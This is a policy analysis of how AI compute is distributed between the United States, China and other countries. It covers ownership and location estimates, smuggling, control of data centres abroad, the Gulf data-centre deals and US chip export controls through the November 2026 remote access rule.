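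Such rankings also leave out most of what China plans to build. Federal Reserve staff charted planned clusters separately from existing ones and left China off the chart of planned ones because they had too little information. A ranking that combines existing and planned clusters can therefore place France above China. The planned French sites in the dataset total about 2.4 million H100e, more than twice what Chinese companies had legally bought by the end of 2025.

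### Following the chips to their owners

Counting chip sales avoids having to find every data centre. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) starts with estimates of how many chips each designer has sold, then divides them among buyers. Few companies publish a list of their chips, so it bases the split on financial disclosures, capital spending, analysts' estimates and studies of the largest data centres.

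Five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had around 5 million H100e, with nearly 4 million of that coming from its TPUs (confidence interval 3.1 to 4.5 million). Chinese companies together had just over 5% of the world total, or a little more than 1 million H100e, and their share had fallen over time.

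The 71% understates total American ownership because the remaining 24% includes compute owned by other American companies, such as xAI and the cloud company CoreWeave. If half of that 24% were American, the US share by ownership would be about 83%.

The 5% figure for China also understates how much compute Chinese companies have. It leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The underlying sales data from You and colleagues cover the flagship chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, but not chips from smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon.

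Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025. Adding these to the chips that Chinese companies bought openly raises China's share of global AI compute from about 5% to between 8% and 9%. The low end of the smuggling estimate gives a share of about 7%, and the high end gives about 13%.

Most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use (Epoch AI, *Data on AI Chip Owners*, 2026). OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon. This matters little for a comparison between countries, as long as the developer and the chip owner are both American.

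### Following the chips across borders

The most recent estimate of where AI chips are located comes from Epoch AI, which puts 72% of the compute since 2022 in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses the same data to put about 10% in China, which leaves 18% for all other countries. Melito and Juniewicz, who introduced the figures in October 2026, combined customs records from around the world with estimates of domestic production, so the Chinese share includes chips that China makes itself.

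This method works because nearly every advanced chip crosses a border on its way to a data centre. The records cover small sites as well as famous ones, which makes them clearly better than a search for announcements.

Customs forms give a shipment's value and broad category but seldom the chip model, so converting dollars into compute requires an assumption about price. Colossus cost about $7 billion for 200,000 chips of the H100 generation, or $35,000 per H100e, and newer chips cost less for the same computing power. The estimate must also avoid counting a server twice when it travels from Taiwan to Mexico and then to Texas.

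Chinese and Malaysian trade records disagree by even more than the American and Taiwanese ones do. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. This sixfold discrepancy has a modest effect on national shares. At Colossus's price per H100e, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 90,000 H100e, less than half a percent of the chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. It would take several errors of that kind, all in the same direction, to move China's share by two or three percentage points.

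The hyperscalers own 71% of the world's compute, and the United States hosts 72%. The closeness of the two figures is a coincidence. The two groups of chips overlap heavily, but the hyperscalers have some of their chips in other countries, and the United States hosts many chips that belong to other companies.

### The projection for the end of 2026

Konstantin Pilz, who led the supercomputer study, wrote *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (2026) with Khan for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They project that at the end of 2026 the United States will have 11 times as much AI compute as China by location and 8.1 times as much by use.

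The gap between the two ratios comes mainly from offshore rental. Pilz and Khan project that Chinese companies will rent about 670,000 B300e abroad, a third of all the compute they can use. That implies a total of about 2.01 million B300e, of which 1.34 million would be in China.

Multiplying by the ratios gives 14.7 million B300e in the United States (11 × 1.34 million) and 16.3 million B300e in use by American companies (8.1 × 2.01 million).

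| Way of counting | United States (million B300e) | China (million B300e) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By location | 14.7 | 1.34 | 11 to 1 |
| By use | 16.3 | 2.01 | 8.1 to 1 |
| By use, if American companies took over all the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | 17.0 | 1.34 | 12.7 to 1 |

China's total rises by half when compute is counted by who uses it rather than by where it is located. If the American figure had stayed at 14.7 million, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would have fallen to 7.3 to 1. It falls only to 8.1 to 1 because American companies also gain about 10%. They evidently use more compute in other countries than foreigners use in the United States. The 10% is approximate because the published numbers are rounded, but the American gain would disappear only if rentals made up less than about 26% of Chinese access.

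These figures fit with Grunewald (2026), who writes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's compute. Epoch AI's median of 660,000 smuggled H100e equals about 260,000 B300e. Together with the rented chips, that comes to 930,000 B300e, or 46% of the 2.01 million. The smuggling estimate stops at the end of 2025, and more recent evidence suggests a larger number. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China.

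Pilz and Khan also compare the five largest AI developers in each country, which better indicates who can train the best models. They project a US-to-China ratio of 10 to 1, with an 80% interval of 6 to 18. This is higher than the ratio for all users, which implies that the top five developers' share of national compute is about 1.2 times as large in the US as in China.

Measured by memory bandwidth instead of calculating speed, the US lead is 6.2 to 1 rather than 10 to 1. Chinese companies must therefore have about 1.6 times as much bandwidth per unit of calculating speed as US companies. Nvidia's H20, which has about eight times the H100's bandwidth per H100e, could account for this. If H20s supplied just 9% of the Chinese developers' H100e and all other chips on both sides resembled the H100, the ratio would fall from 10 to about 6.2. In practice, other chips must contribute to the difference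 too. China's disadvantage in inference, which depends heavily on bandwidth, is therefore smaller than the usual count of H100e implies.

### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | What it counts | Date | US | China | Everyone else | US to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | Large systems found in public sources, by location | March 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% | 5 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, chip owners | Chips by owner, without smuggled chips or chips rented abroad | End of 2025 | More than 71% | Just over 5% | Less than 24% | At least 13 to 1 |
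| Epoch AI, chip imports | Compute since 2022, by location | October 2026 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% | 7 to 1 |
| Pilz and Khan | All compute, by location | End of 2026 (projection) | | | | 11 to 1 |
| Pilz and Khan | All compute, by use | End of 2026 (projection) | | | | 8.1 to 1 |
| Pilz and Khan | Five largest developers in each country | End of 2026 (projection) | | | | 10 to 1 (6 to 18) |

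Pilz and colleagues' estimate of China's share, 15%, is higher than later estimates partly because it dates from March 2025. The world's stock of compute tripled during 2025, and most of the new chips went to American companies. The rest of the difference probably comes from their sample, mainly because it was missing TPUs.

Epoch AI's two estimates for China, 5% based on ownership and 10% based on trade data, are closer than they look. Counting smuggled chips raises the ownership figure to between 8% and 9%, and counting chips from the smaller Chinese designers would bring it closer still to 10%.

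The two newest estimates by location, 7 to 1 and 11 to 1, are harder to reconcile. Pilz and Khan's figures imply stocks of about 37 million H100e in the United States and 3.4 million in China. If the world total reached 52 million by the end of 2026, near the middle of Epoch AI's forecast, the American share would be 72%, the same as in the trade data, but the Chinese share would be less than 7%. The two estimates would then match for the United States but differ by roughly 1.8 million H100e for China.

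That is nearly three times the median estimate for all chips smuggled up to the end of 2025, so smuggling alone is unlikely to account for it. China's own production may explain more, since Huawei does not publish its output and outsiders have to estimate it from the supply of components. Some chips may also have reached China but not yet been put into operation.

All these ratios are less precise than they look. Pilz and Khan's 80% interval runs from 6 to 18, which includes Wang's 7 to 1, Parrack's 9 to 1 and nearly every figure in the table. Their interval covers only the largest developers, but the uncertainty about the two countries as a whole is probably similar. A government that planned on 11 to 1 should not be surprised to face 7 to 1. The evidence rules out both parity and a US lead as small as 2 to 1. Half of the US share of 72% would be 36%, more than three times China's share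 in the trade data.

The rest of the world's share is also uncertain, because most estimates obtain it by subtraction. It is 18% in the trade data and 10% in the sample of supercomputers, a gap one would expect if the sample missed many smaller sites. If the 18% is right, the rest of the world hosts more AI compute than China does. Much of that compute serves foreign users. At a world total of 52 million H100e, the rest of the world would have about 9.4 million. Chinese companies rent chips abroad worth 1.7 million H100e, which would be almost a fifth of that amount if none of the chips were in the United States.

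Compute can be rented to new users much faster than it can be moved to another country. In November 2026, as new American chip rules took effect, data centres in Asia began looking for customers in the United States. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) quotes the head of the trading firm Liquid Compute, who described them as "trying to broker it into the US". If American companies took over everything that Chinese companies rent abroad, the US lead, measured by who uses the compute, would rise from 8.1 to 1 to nearly 13 to 1.

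## Who controls AI compute outside the United States?

About 18% of the world's AI compute is outside both the United States and China. American companies run much of it and designed nearly all the chips, so American law reaches well beyond American territory. The host countries control the land and electricity. As a result, two or more governments can usually interfere with a data centre abroad, each in a different way.

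### Four layers of control

A data centre has a location, an owner, an operator (the company that runs the machines or sells access to them through the cloud) and a chip supplier. All four are American at a Google site in Iowa that uses Google's own TPU chips, but elsewhere they are often from different countries.

Location gives a government the most direct power over compute. The host state can inspect a data center, cut off its electricity or seize the machines. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, argue that every state, however small, has this kind of authority, and that no other kind is easier to enforce. A host could, for example, refuse to let a company train a model until auditors had checked the algorithms and data.

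A state can also regulate its own companies when they act abroad. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American law enforcement can get a warrant for data that a US company holds in any country, and China's National Intelligence Law may reach Chinese companies abroad in a similar way. A government could order an owner to sell a site, but it can often do more through the operator, which knows who its customers are and can suspend an account within minutes. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) therefore propose that governments use cloud companies as intermediaries to keep records, check what AI developers say about their compute use, and enforce rules. They also warn that the United States and China would have strong incentives to misuse any access this gave them.

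Operators have already cut off customers for political reasons. In July 2025, the US company Microsoft suspended the accounts of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the accounts within days.

The chip supplier's government can refuse to license exports of new chips, or attach conditions to the licences it grants. A refusal takes time to do harm, because chips already delivered keep working. Nvidia wrote in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switch.

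| Layer | Government with authority | What it can do | How soon it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Host country | Inspect the site, cut off power, seize machines | Minutes to days |
| Owner | Owner's home country | Order a sale, end leases, freeze assets | Weeks to months |
| Operator | Operator's home country | Demand data and customer records, suspend customers | Minutes to days |
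| Chip supplier | Supplier's home country | Refuse new and replacement chips, set conditions of use | Months to years |

The country hosting a data center may forbid what the operator's home government demands, and the operator then has to choose which law to break. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a legal claim gives a government control only if the government can enforce it and the operator cooperates.

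### Who runs the data centres

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how often foreign data centres could be subject to American law through their operators. They searched for projects in 193 countries by putting a standard question to an AI search tool, then checked the results by hand. By the third quarter of 2024 they had found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, with a reported value of $360 billion. They recorded each project's operator and used the project's value as a rough measure of its compute.

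| Operator | Share of all projects | Share of total value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI project value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic (outside the US and China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but theirs are on average about four times as large as the others. Companies from the host country run only 11% of the projects by value, so a government that pays for a data centre at home may still depend on a foreign company to run it. Chinese operators have little presence outside China, and most of it is in Africa and South Asia. In 26 countries, all the operators that researchers could link to any investment were American, and in eight they were all Chinese. Only five countries, including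 Saudi Arabia, had both American and Chinese operators.

The main weakness of these figures is that some projects have no known operator. If those projects resemble the rest, the American share of AI project value is about 75% rather than 56%. The search question may also have inflated the American share, because it was about partnerships with large companies. The data also cover China's projects poorly.

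Richardson and colleagues then estimate how much of the world's compute the United States could reach in total. They start with the 54% of capacity that the market research firm Synergy places in the United States and add 48% of the remaining 46%, which gives 76%. But Synergy's figure covers large data centres of all kinds, and the American share of AI compute is higher. The United States has 72% of AI compute, and American companies run 56% to 75% of the 18% that is in neither country, which brings the total to 82% to 85%. This is close to the rough estimate of 83% for American ownership, which came from quite different data.

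Supplying chips extends American reach further. US companies had some role, such as supplying hardware, in projects that accounted for 93% of AI investment. Every AI project that disclosed its GPUs used American-designed ones.

### Compute North, South and desert

The best-known map of AI compute by country is based on a count of cloud regions, which are clusters of connected data centres that a provider offers to customers as one location. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues used the websites of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent to record which Nvidia chips each region offered. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of them, in 30 countries, had GPUs.

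"Compute North vs. Compute South" sorted countries other than the United States and China by the most advanced AI chips available in the clouds it surveyed. Fifteen countries, the "Compute North", had at least the A100, a 2020 chip suitable for training large models. Thirteen more, the "Compute South", had only the V100, a 2017 chip better suited to inference. The rest were "Compute Deserts", with no AI chips in those clouds. Only the United States, with eight cloud regions, and the Netherlands, with one, had the H100.

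Export controls kept the H100 out of Chinese clouds but do not explain why most other countries also had older chips. Industry experts told the researchers that the first large group of AI developers was in the United States, so cloud providers put their best chips there. Developers elsewhere could send training work to those sites with little loss of performance. Inference for a product such as a voice assistant has to run closer to the user to avoid delays, so providers spread older chips more evenly.

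The number of GPU regions in a country does not show how many chips it has. By this count, China was ahead of the United States, with 27 regions against 22. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* uses this method and acknowledges the limitation. Growth in the number of regions does not measure growth in compute either. Six large providers increased their number of regions by only 7% in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue global data center expansion despite geopolitical tensions* (2026), while the world's stock of AI compute tripled.

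The census also left out Google's TPUs, companies' private clusters and government machines. So Finland counted as a Compute Desert even though it hosts LUMI, a European supercomputer with 11,912 AMD GPUs. The categories are more useful for showing where a small company or university could rent a chip locally in 2023 than for comparing national power.

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) examines who owns the data centres and who supplies their chips. It covers nine providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe, which together have about 70% of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the researchers found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, and 24 of those countries had chips suitable for training. Of the 132 regions, the United States had 26, China 22 and the EU 27. Brazil was the only country in South America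 with any, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

American companies run 87 of the 132 AI regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. Only 26 of the regions are in the United States, so American companies must run at least 61 of the 106 elsewhere, or 58%. The EU hosts more AI regions than the United States, but its companies run few of them. The count leaves out small local providers, so it overstates the American share, though probably not by much, since the World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of the world's cloud computing exports.

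Only the United States, China and a few European countries have AI cloud regions on their own territory that their own companies run. Only the United States and China have domestic suppliers of AI chips. The term "sovereign compute" could therefore describe almost any country's data centres or almost none, depending on whether it refers to their location, their operator or their chip supplier. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI all sell products under this label, and Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these products add local control but often shift a buyer's dependence rather than remove it.

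### The Gulf deals

In the 2023 census, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) was a Compute Desert and Saudi Arabia was in the Compute South. Both governments have since set out to become major hosts of AI compute, using their own money, land and energy but American chips.

In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the UAE and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described it as the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the country's national security adviser, leads the project. The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, should cost $30 billion. The partners planned for G42 to build it and for OpenAI and Oracle to operate it.

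In return for Nvidia's chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The White House said in 2025 that the American sites would be at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. If the UAE keeps that promise, its data centre campus cannot reduce the American lead over the UAE in absolute terms. But the investment adds to American compute only if it pays for data centres that investors would not have built anyway.

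The deal provided for 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. If all of them were B300s, a year's supply would provide about 1.26 million H100 equivalents of computing power, more than Chinese companies had legally bought by the end of 2025.

Actual licences have been smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. Each company's limit was 7% of the annual figure in the UAE deal, although American companies operating in the UAE can get their own licences.

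The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were due in 2026. In December, *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that the two buildings for this phase were complete. They may still lack working chips. Humain expects to run about 27,000 GPUs on 84 megawatts, or about 3.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 200 megawatts would run some 64,000 GPUs, nearly twice the number covered by G42's first licence. If they were B300s, they would supply about 160,000 H100 equivalents, or roughly 0.3% of the world's compute at the end of 2026.

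Saudi Arabia's Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of data center capacity and is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Its firm orders are far smaller. An expanded agreement with Nvidia covers 84 megawatts, with the first chips due in the last quarter of 2026 and the rest in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of those megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. If compute is counted by who uses it, about 60% of the expansion would be American.

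In November 2026 Humain also arranged loans of up to $667 million from a Saudi state fund. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) divides the total into $293 million for about 25 megawatts of GPUs and $373 million for power connections that could eventually serve 1 gigawatt. At the same price per megawatt, GPUs for 6 gigawatts would cost about $70 billion.

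Humain will also need customers. It has signed up Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, as the first for its planned campus at Neom (Arab News, *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*, 2026). But Hancock (2026) warned in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* that finding enough customers could be difficult. Foreign customers would make the Saudi data centres profitable but leave less compute for Saudi users.

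Gulf money gives the two states some influence in return. OpenAI signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, investment funds and energy companies in the autumn of 2026, and regional funds were reportedly discussing investing in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. A large investor in OpenAI has a better chance of being heard by the US government than a customer who only buys chips, but the government still decides whether to grant export licences.

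### The war with Iran

Contracts and licences do not protect data centres from military attack. In the war that began in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March, the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. Iran put these data centres out of service without having legal authority over any layer of them. American ownership probably made them more attractive targets.

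In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked.

Six people familiar with the project said the UAE was revising its plans, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The first phase would continue with added protection, but the remaining capacity would probably be spread across the country instead of filling one 26-square-kilometre campus. Officials were considering underground halls, air defences, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

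Spreading chips across smaller data centres would add to construction costs and make large training runs harder, because those runs need chips close together. Such a network would suit the UAE's ambition to sell AI services better than any ambition to train the largest models.

### Who could switch the chips off?

The UAE could shut down Stargate UAE within minutes by cutting its power. It would lose the income and probably any chance of getting more American chips, so this is a threat to use only in an extreme crisis. It could also seize the machines and try to run them itself.

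The United States could order OpenAI and Oracle to stop operating the site. Emirati users would immediately lose access to OpenAI's models there, but the chips would remain in the UAE. G42 has its own engineers, and open-weight models run on Nvidia's chips without OpenAI's involvement. G42 could probably get at least part of the cluster working again, in breach of its licences, and use it for several years without new chips. Nvidia could stop providing support and replacements, which would gradually reduce the number of working chips.

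The American government has more influence over the growth of the campus than over chips already installed there. It has less control over Humain wherever the Saudi company operates the data centre itself, because there would be no American operator to give orders to. It could still stop American customers from renting the chips and refuse to allow new ones. Both Gulf states depend so heavily on one supplier, Nvidia, that Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, treated trouble inside the company as a threat to their plans.

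### Should the United States place compute abroad?

In January 2025 the Biden administration capped exports of AI chips to most countries. The Trump administration dropped the caps that May and then began promoting exports. An executive order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data centre equipment, data systems, models, security measures and applications. The government supports the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The sellers must still follow export controls.

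CNAS made the strategic case for exports that same month. It argues that the country that supplies the world's compute will have the most influence over how others use it, and that American data centres can keep Chinese ones out. It also argues that export caps annoy allies and encourage buyers to look for other suppliers. The Gulf also has energy and quick permits, which American developers lack. CNAS would still keep the training of the most advanced models in the United States and its closest allies, such as Britain and Australia, and supply other partners with less powerful clusters under security safeguards.

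One objection is that there is little Chinese competition to keep out. In the review of 775 data centres, Chinese companies operated data centres representing about 1% of investment outside China, and almost none of the AI projects. Supporters can answer that these data end in 2024 and that early positions tend to last. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest this too, attributing the concentration of advanced chips in the United States partly to where AI developers first settled. A country that builds its services around American chips and clouds would find it expensive to switch later. This is a good reason to sell early, but it does not necessarily justify selling half a million chips a year to one country.

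While high-bandwidth memory is scarce, exporting AI chips may leave American companies with fewer. If American data centres have power available, each B300 sent to Abu Dhabi is one they could have used. If they are waiting for grid connections, the same chip would otherwise sit in a warehouse. The case for exports therefore depends on whether chips or electricity is harder to get, which can change from year to year.

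Security is the stronger reason to keep the largest clusters in the United States. An adversary could steal a model's parameters, a host country could seize the machines, and Iran has shown that it can hit a data centre. Chinese firms can also rent chips in data centres abroad. But concentrating everything in the United States would make American companies compete for the same power lines and give foreign governments a reason to finance alternatives to Nvidia.

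CNAS's compromise is sensible in principle, but it is hard to apply to the Abu Dhabi campus. A single year's allotment of 500,000 B300s would have nearly twice the computing power of Amazon's New Carlisle site, which was recently the world's largest. The safeguards would have to govern who trains models at the campus, because its size would not prevent training. Slow licensing may unintentionally keep foreign sites smaller than the largest ones. If the record for computing power at a single site keeps doubling every seven months, a cluster designed to match the record but delivered 14 months late would open with a quarter of the record computing power.

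## How does the United States restrict access to AI chips?

The United States restricts access to AI chips through export controls, which require a government licence to send listed goods to certain countries or users. Since October 2022 it has used them to keep the best AI chips out of China. It has changed the rules many times since, usually to close a loophole that Chinese buyers had found, but sometimes to let sales resume.

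### Cutting off and watching

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect). One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After September 2001, the United States searched SWIFT's records for terrorist financing, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

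Chips fit the chokepoint half of the theory, but the most important hub, TSMC, is in Taiwan, so American officials need a legal way to restrict its sales.

The panopticon effect, in which a state gathers information from a network it controls, applies poorly to chips. Every payment sends a new message through SWIFT, but a chip leaves TSMC's factory only once. It may then pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before anyone switches it on, and no message goes back to Washington. This also weakens the chokepoint, because a government that cannot track chips struggles to deny them to one country while selling them to that country's neighbours.

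### What counts as an advanced chip

US law rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. If the result differs between precisions, the highest one counts. The H100 does 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It runs half as fast at 16 bits, which gives the same TPP.

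Under the thresholds set in October 2023, a data centre chip needs a licence for export to China if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. The rules also limit performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that designers cannot avoid the threshold by selling several small chips in place of a large one. A chip with a lower TPP still needs a licence if its density is too high for its TPP. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below both limits. Its TPP of 2,368 is just under a limit of 2,400, and its density of about 2.9 is just under the limit of 3.2 for chips with a TPP below 2,400.

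| Chip | Fastest rating for TPP (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 at 16 bits | 4,992 | 2.0 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H20 | 296 at 8 bits | 2,368 | 4.0 | Stopped in April 2025, allowed again that summer |
| H100 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 3.35 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H200 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 4.8 | Case by case since January 2026 |
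| B30A (reported) | 7,500 at 4 bits | 30,000 | 4.0 | Refused in November 2025 |
| B300 | 15,000 at 4 bits | 60,000 | 8.0 | Restricted |

Like the H100-equivalent, TPP does not measure memory. The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20 but only 1.2 times the memory bandwidth.

### Reaching factories abroad

US export licence rules ordinarily cover goods made in the United States or shipped from it, but the foreign direct product rule extends them to goods made elsewhere with American technology. If a factory uses American design software or machines to make an advanced chip, that chip falls under US export law even if it never enters the United States. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses both, so TSMC needs American permission to make such chips for a Chinese customer. According to Converge Digest, the October 2022 controls widened the rule to cover advanced computing chips and items for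 supercomputers.

The rule works only if the foundry knows who its customer is. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), reports that TSMC breached the controls in 2023 and 2024 by making nearly three million processors for Huawei's Ascend chips, which Huawei had ordered through intermediaries. In January 2025 the Commerce Department therefore told foundries to presume that any advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless an approved designer or packaging firm confirms that it is not.

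Separate controls cover what China would need to make its own chips. In December 2024, the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory and added 140 companies to its list of restricted buyers. Restricting chipmaking tools requires the cooperation of other governments. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine to China. In 2023, the Dutch government also began requiring licences for the more advanced of ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and Japan did the same for 23 types of equipment. The US rules of October 2023 aligned American policy with the Dutch and Japanese controls, according to The China Project's *The latest U.S. chip export controls*.

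CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* notes that the December 2024 US rules exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands because they had adopted similar controls of their own. The exemption lets the Dutch and Japanese governments decide what to restrict, and they have been slower than the United States to restrict the servicing of chipmaking machines already in China.

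### Four years of changing rules

The October 2022 rules restricted a chip only if it had both a high processing score and a fast connection to other chips. Nvidia soon offered China the A800, which had the same processor as the A100 but a slower connection. The Chinese speech recognition company iFlytek got around the rules by renting A100s through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. The surveillance company SenseTime was accused of buying chips through intermediaries.

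In October 2023 the Commerce Department stopped using connection speed to decide which chips to restrict, so the A800's slower connections no longer exempted it (Access Partnership, *Access Alert*). CNAS (2023) described the aim of the controls as keeping as large a lead over China as possible. It also noted that access through the cloud was still unresolved, and the issue remained unresolved for three more years.

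In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule capped AI chip exports worldwide and put the parameters of some AI models under export control. The Trump administration dropped the caps that May but did not formally withdraw most of the rule until November 2026.

US policy on direct chip sales to China changed direction several times in 2025. In April the administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, and the company wrote off $4.5 billion in stock and orders. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from those sales. Chinese regulators then told companies not to buy the chip. In November President Trump refused to allow sales of the B30A, which reportedly offered half the performance of a B300 at half the price. A month later he approved sales of the H200.

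A January 2026 rule set the terms for exporting the H200 to China. The Commerce Department reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second, which includes the H200 but not the B30A. The seller must show that American customers have enough supply, limit shipments to China to half the volume sold in the United States, and have an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips. The buyer must have security procedures to prevent misuse. The government also collects a 25% tariff on the chips when they enter the United States for testing.

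The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that this policy creates ambiguity and enforcement problems, and gives China chips it could not otherwise get. Because the chips must be tested in the United States, officials can inspect them there, but it is much harder to check what a Chinese buyer later does with an H200.

According to documents described in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026), the administration approved very large sales to Chinese companies. But by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg reporting. The same source reports that less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter.

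### The remote access rule

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips that they could not buy. A cloud customer receives the results of a computation while the chip stays where it is. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power this way was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

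A new rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, at one data centre or across several that work as a unit.

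That threshold is low, since dividing 12 million by each chip's score gives about 760 H100s or 200 B300s, which need roughly half a megawatt of power. To rent without a licence the 670,000 B300e that Pilz and Khan projected, Chinese companies would have to spread them over more than 3,000 unconnected data centres. Nvidia's own restrictions were far looser. According to Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026), the company told cloud partners abroad shortly before the rule to keep at least 51% of their business non-Chinese. Under that quota, a site with 10,000 B300s could have rented 4,900 to Chinese customers.

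The rule also covers chips already abroad. An operator serving Chinese customers above the threshold before 19 November has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat is mainly to withhold new chips, so it should work best on operators that plan to grow. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, which suggests that they could be challenged in court. Morales (2026) reports in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that Nvidia told its customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients.

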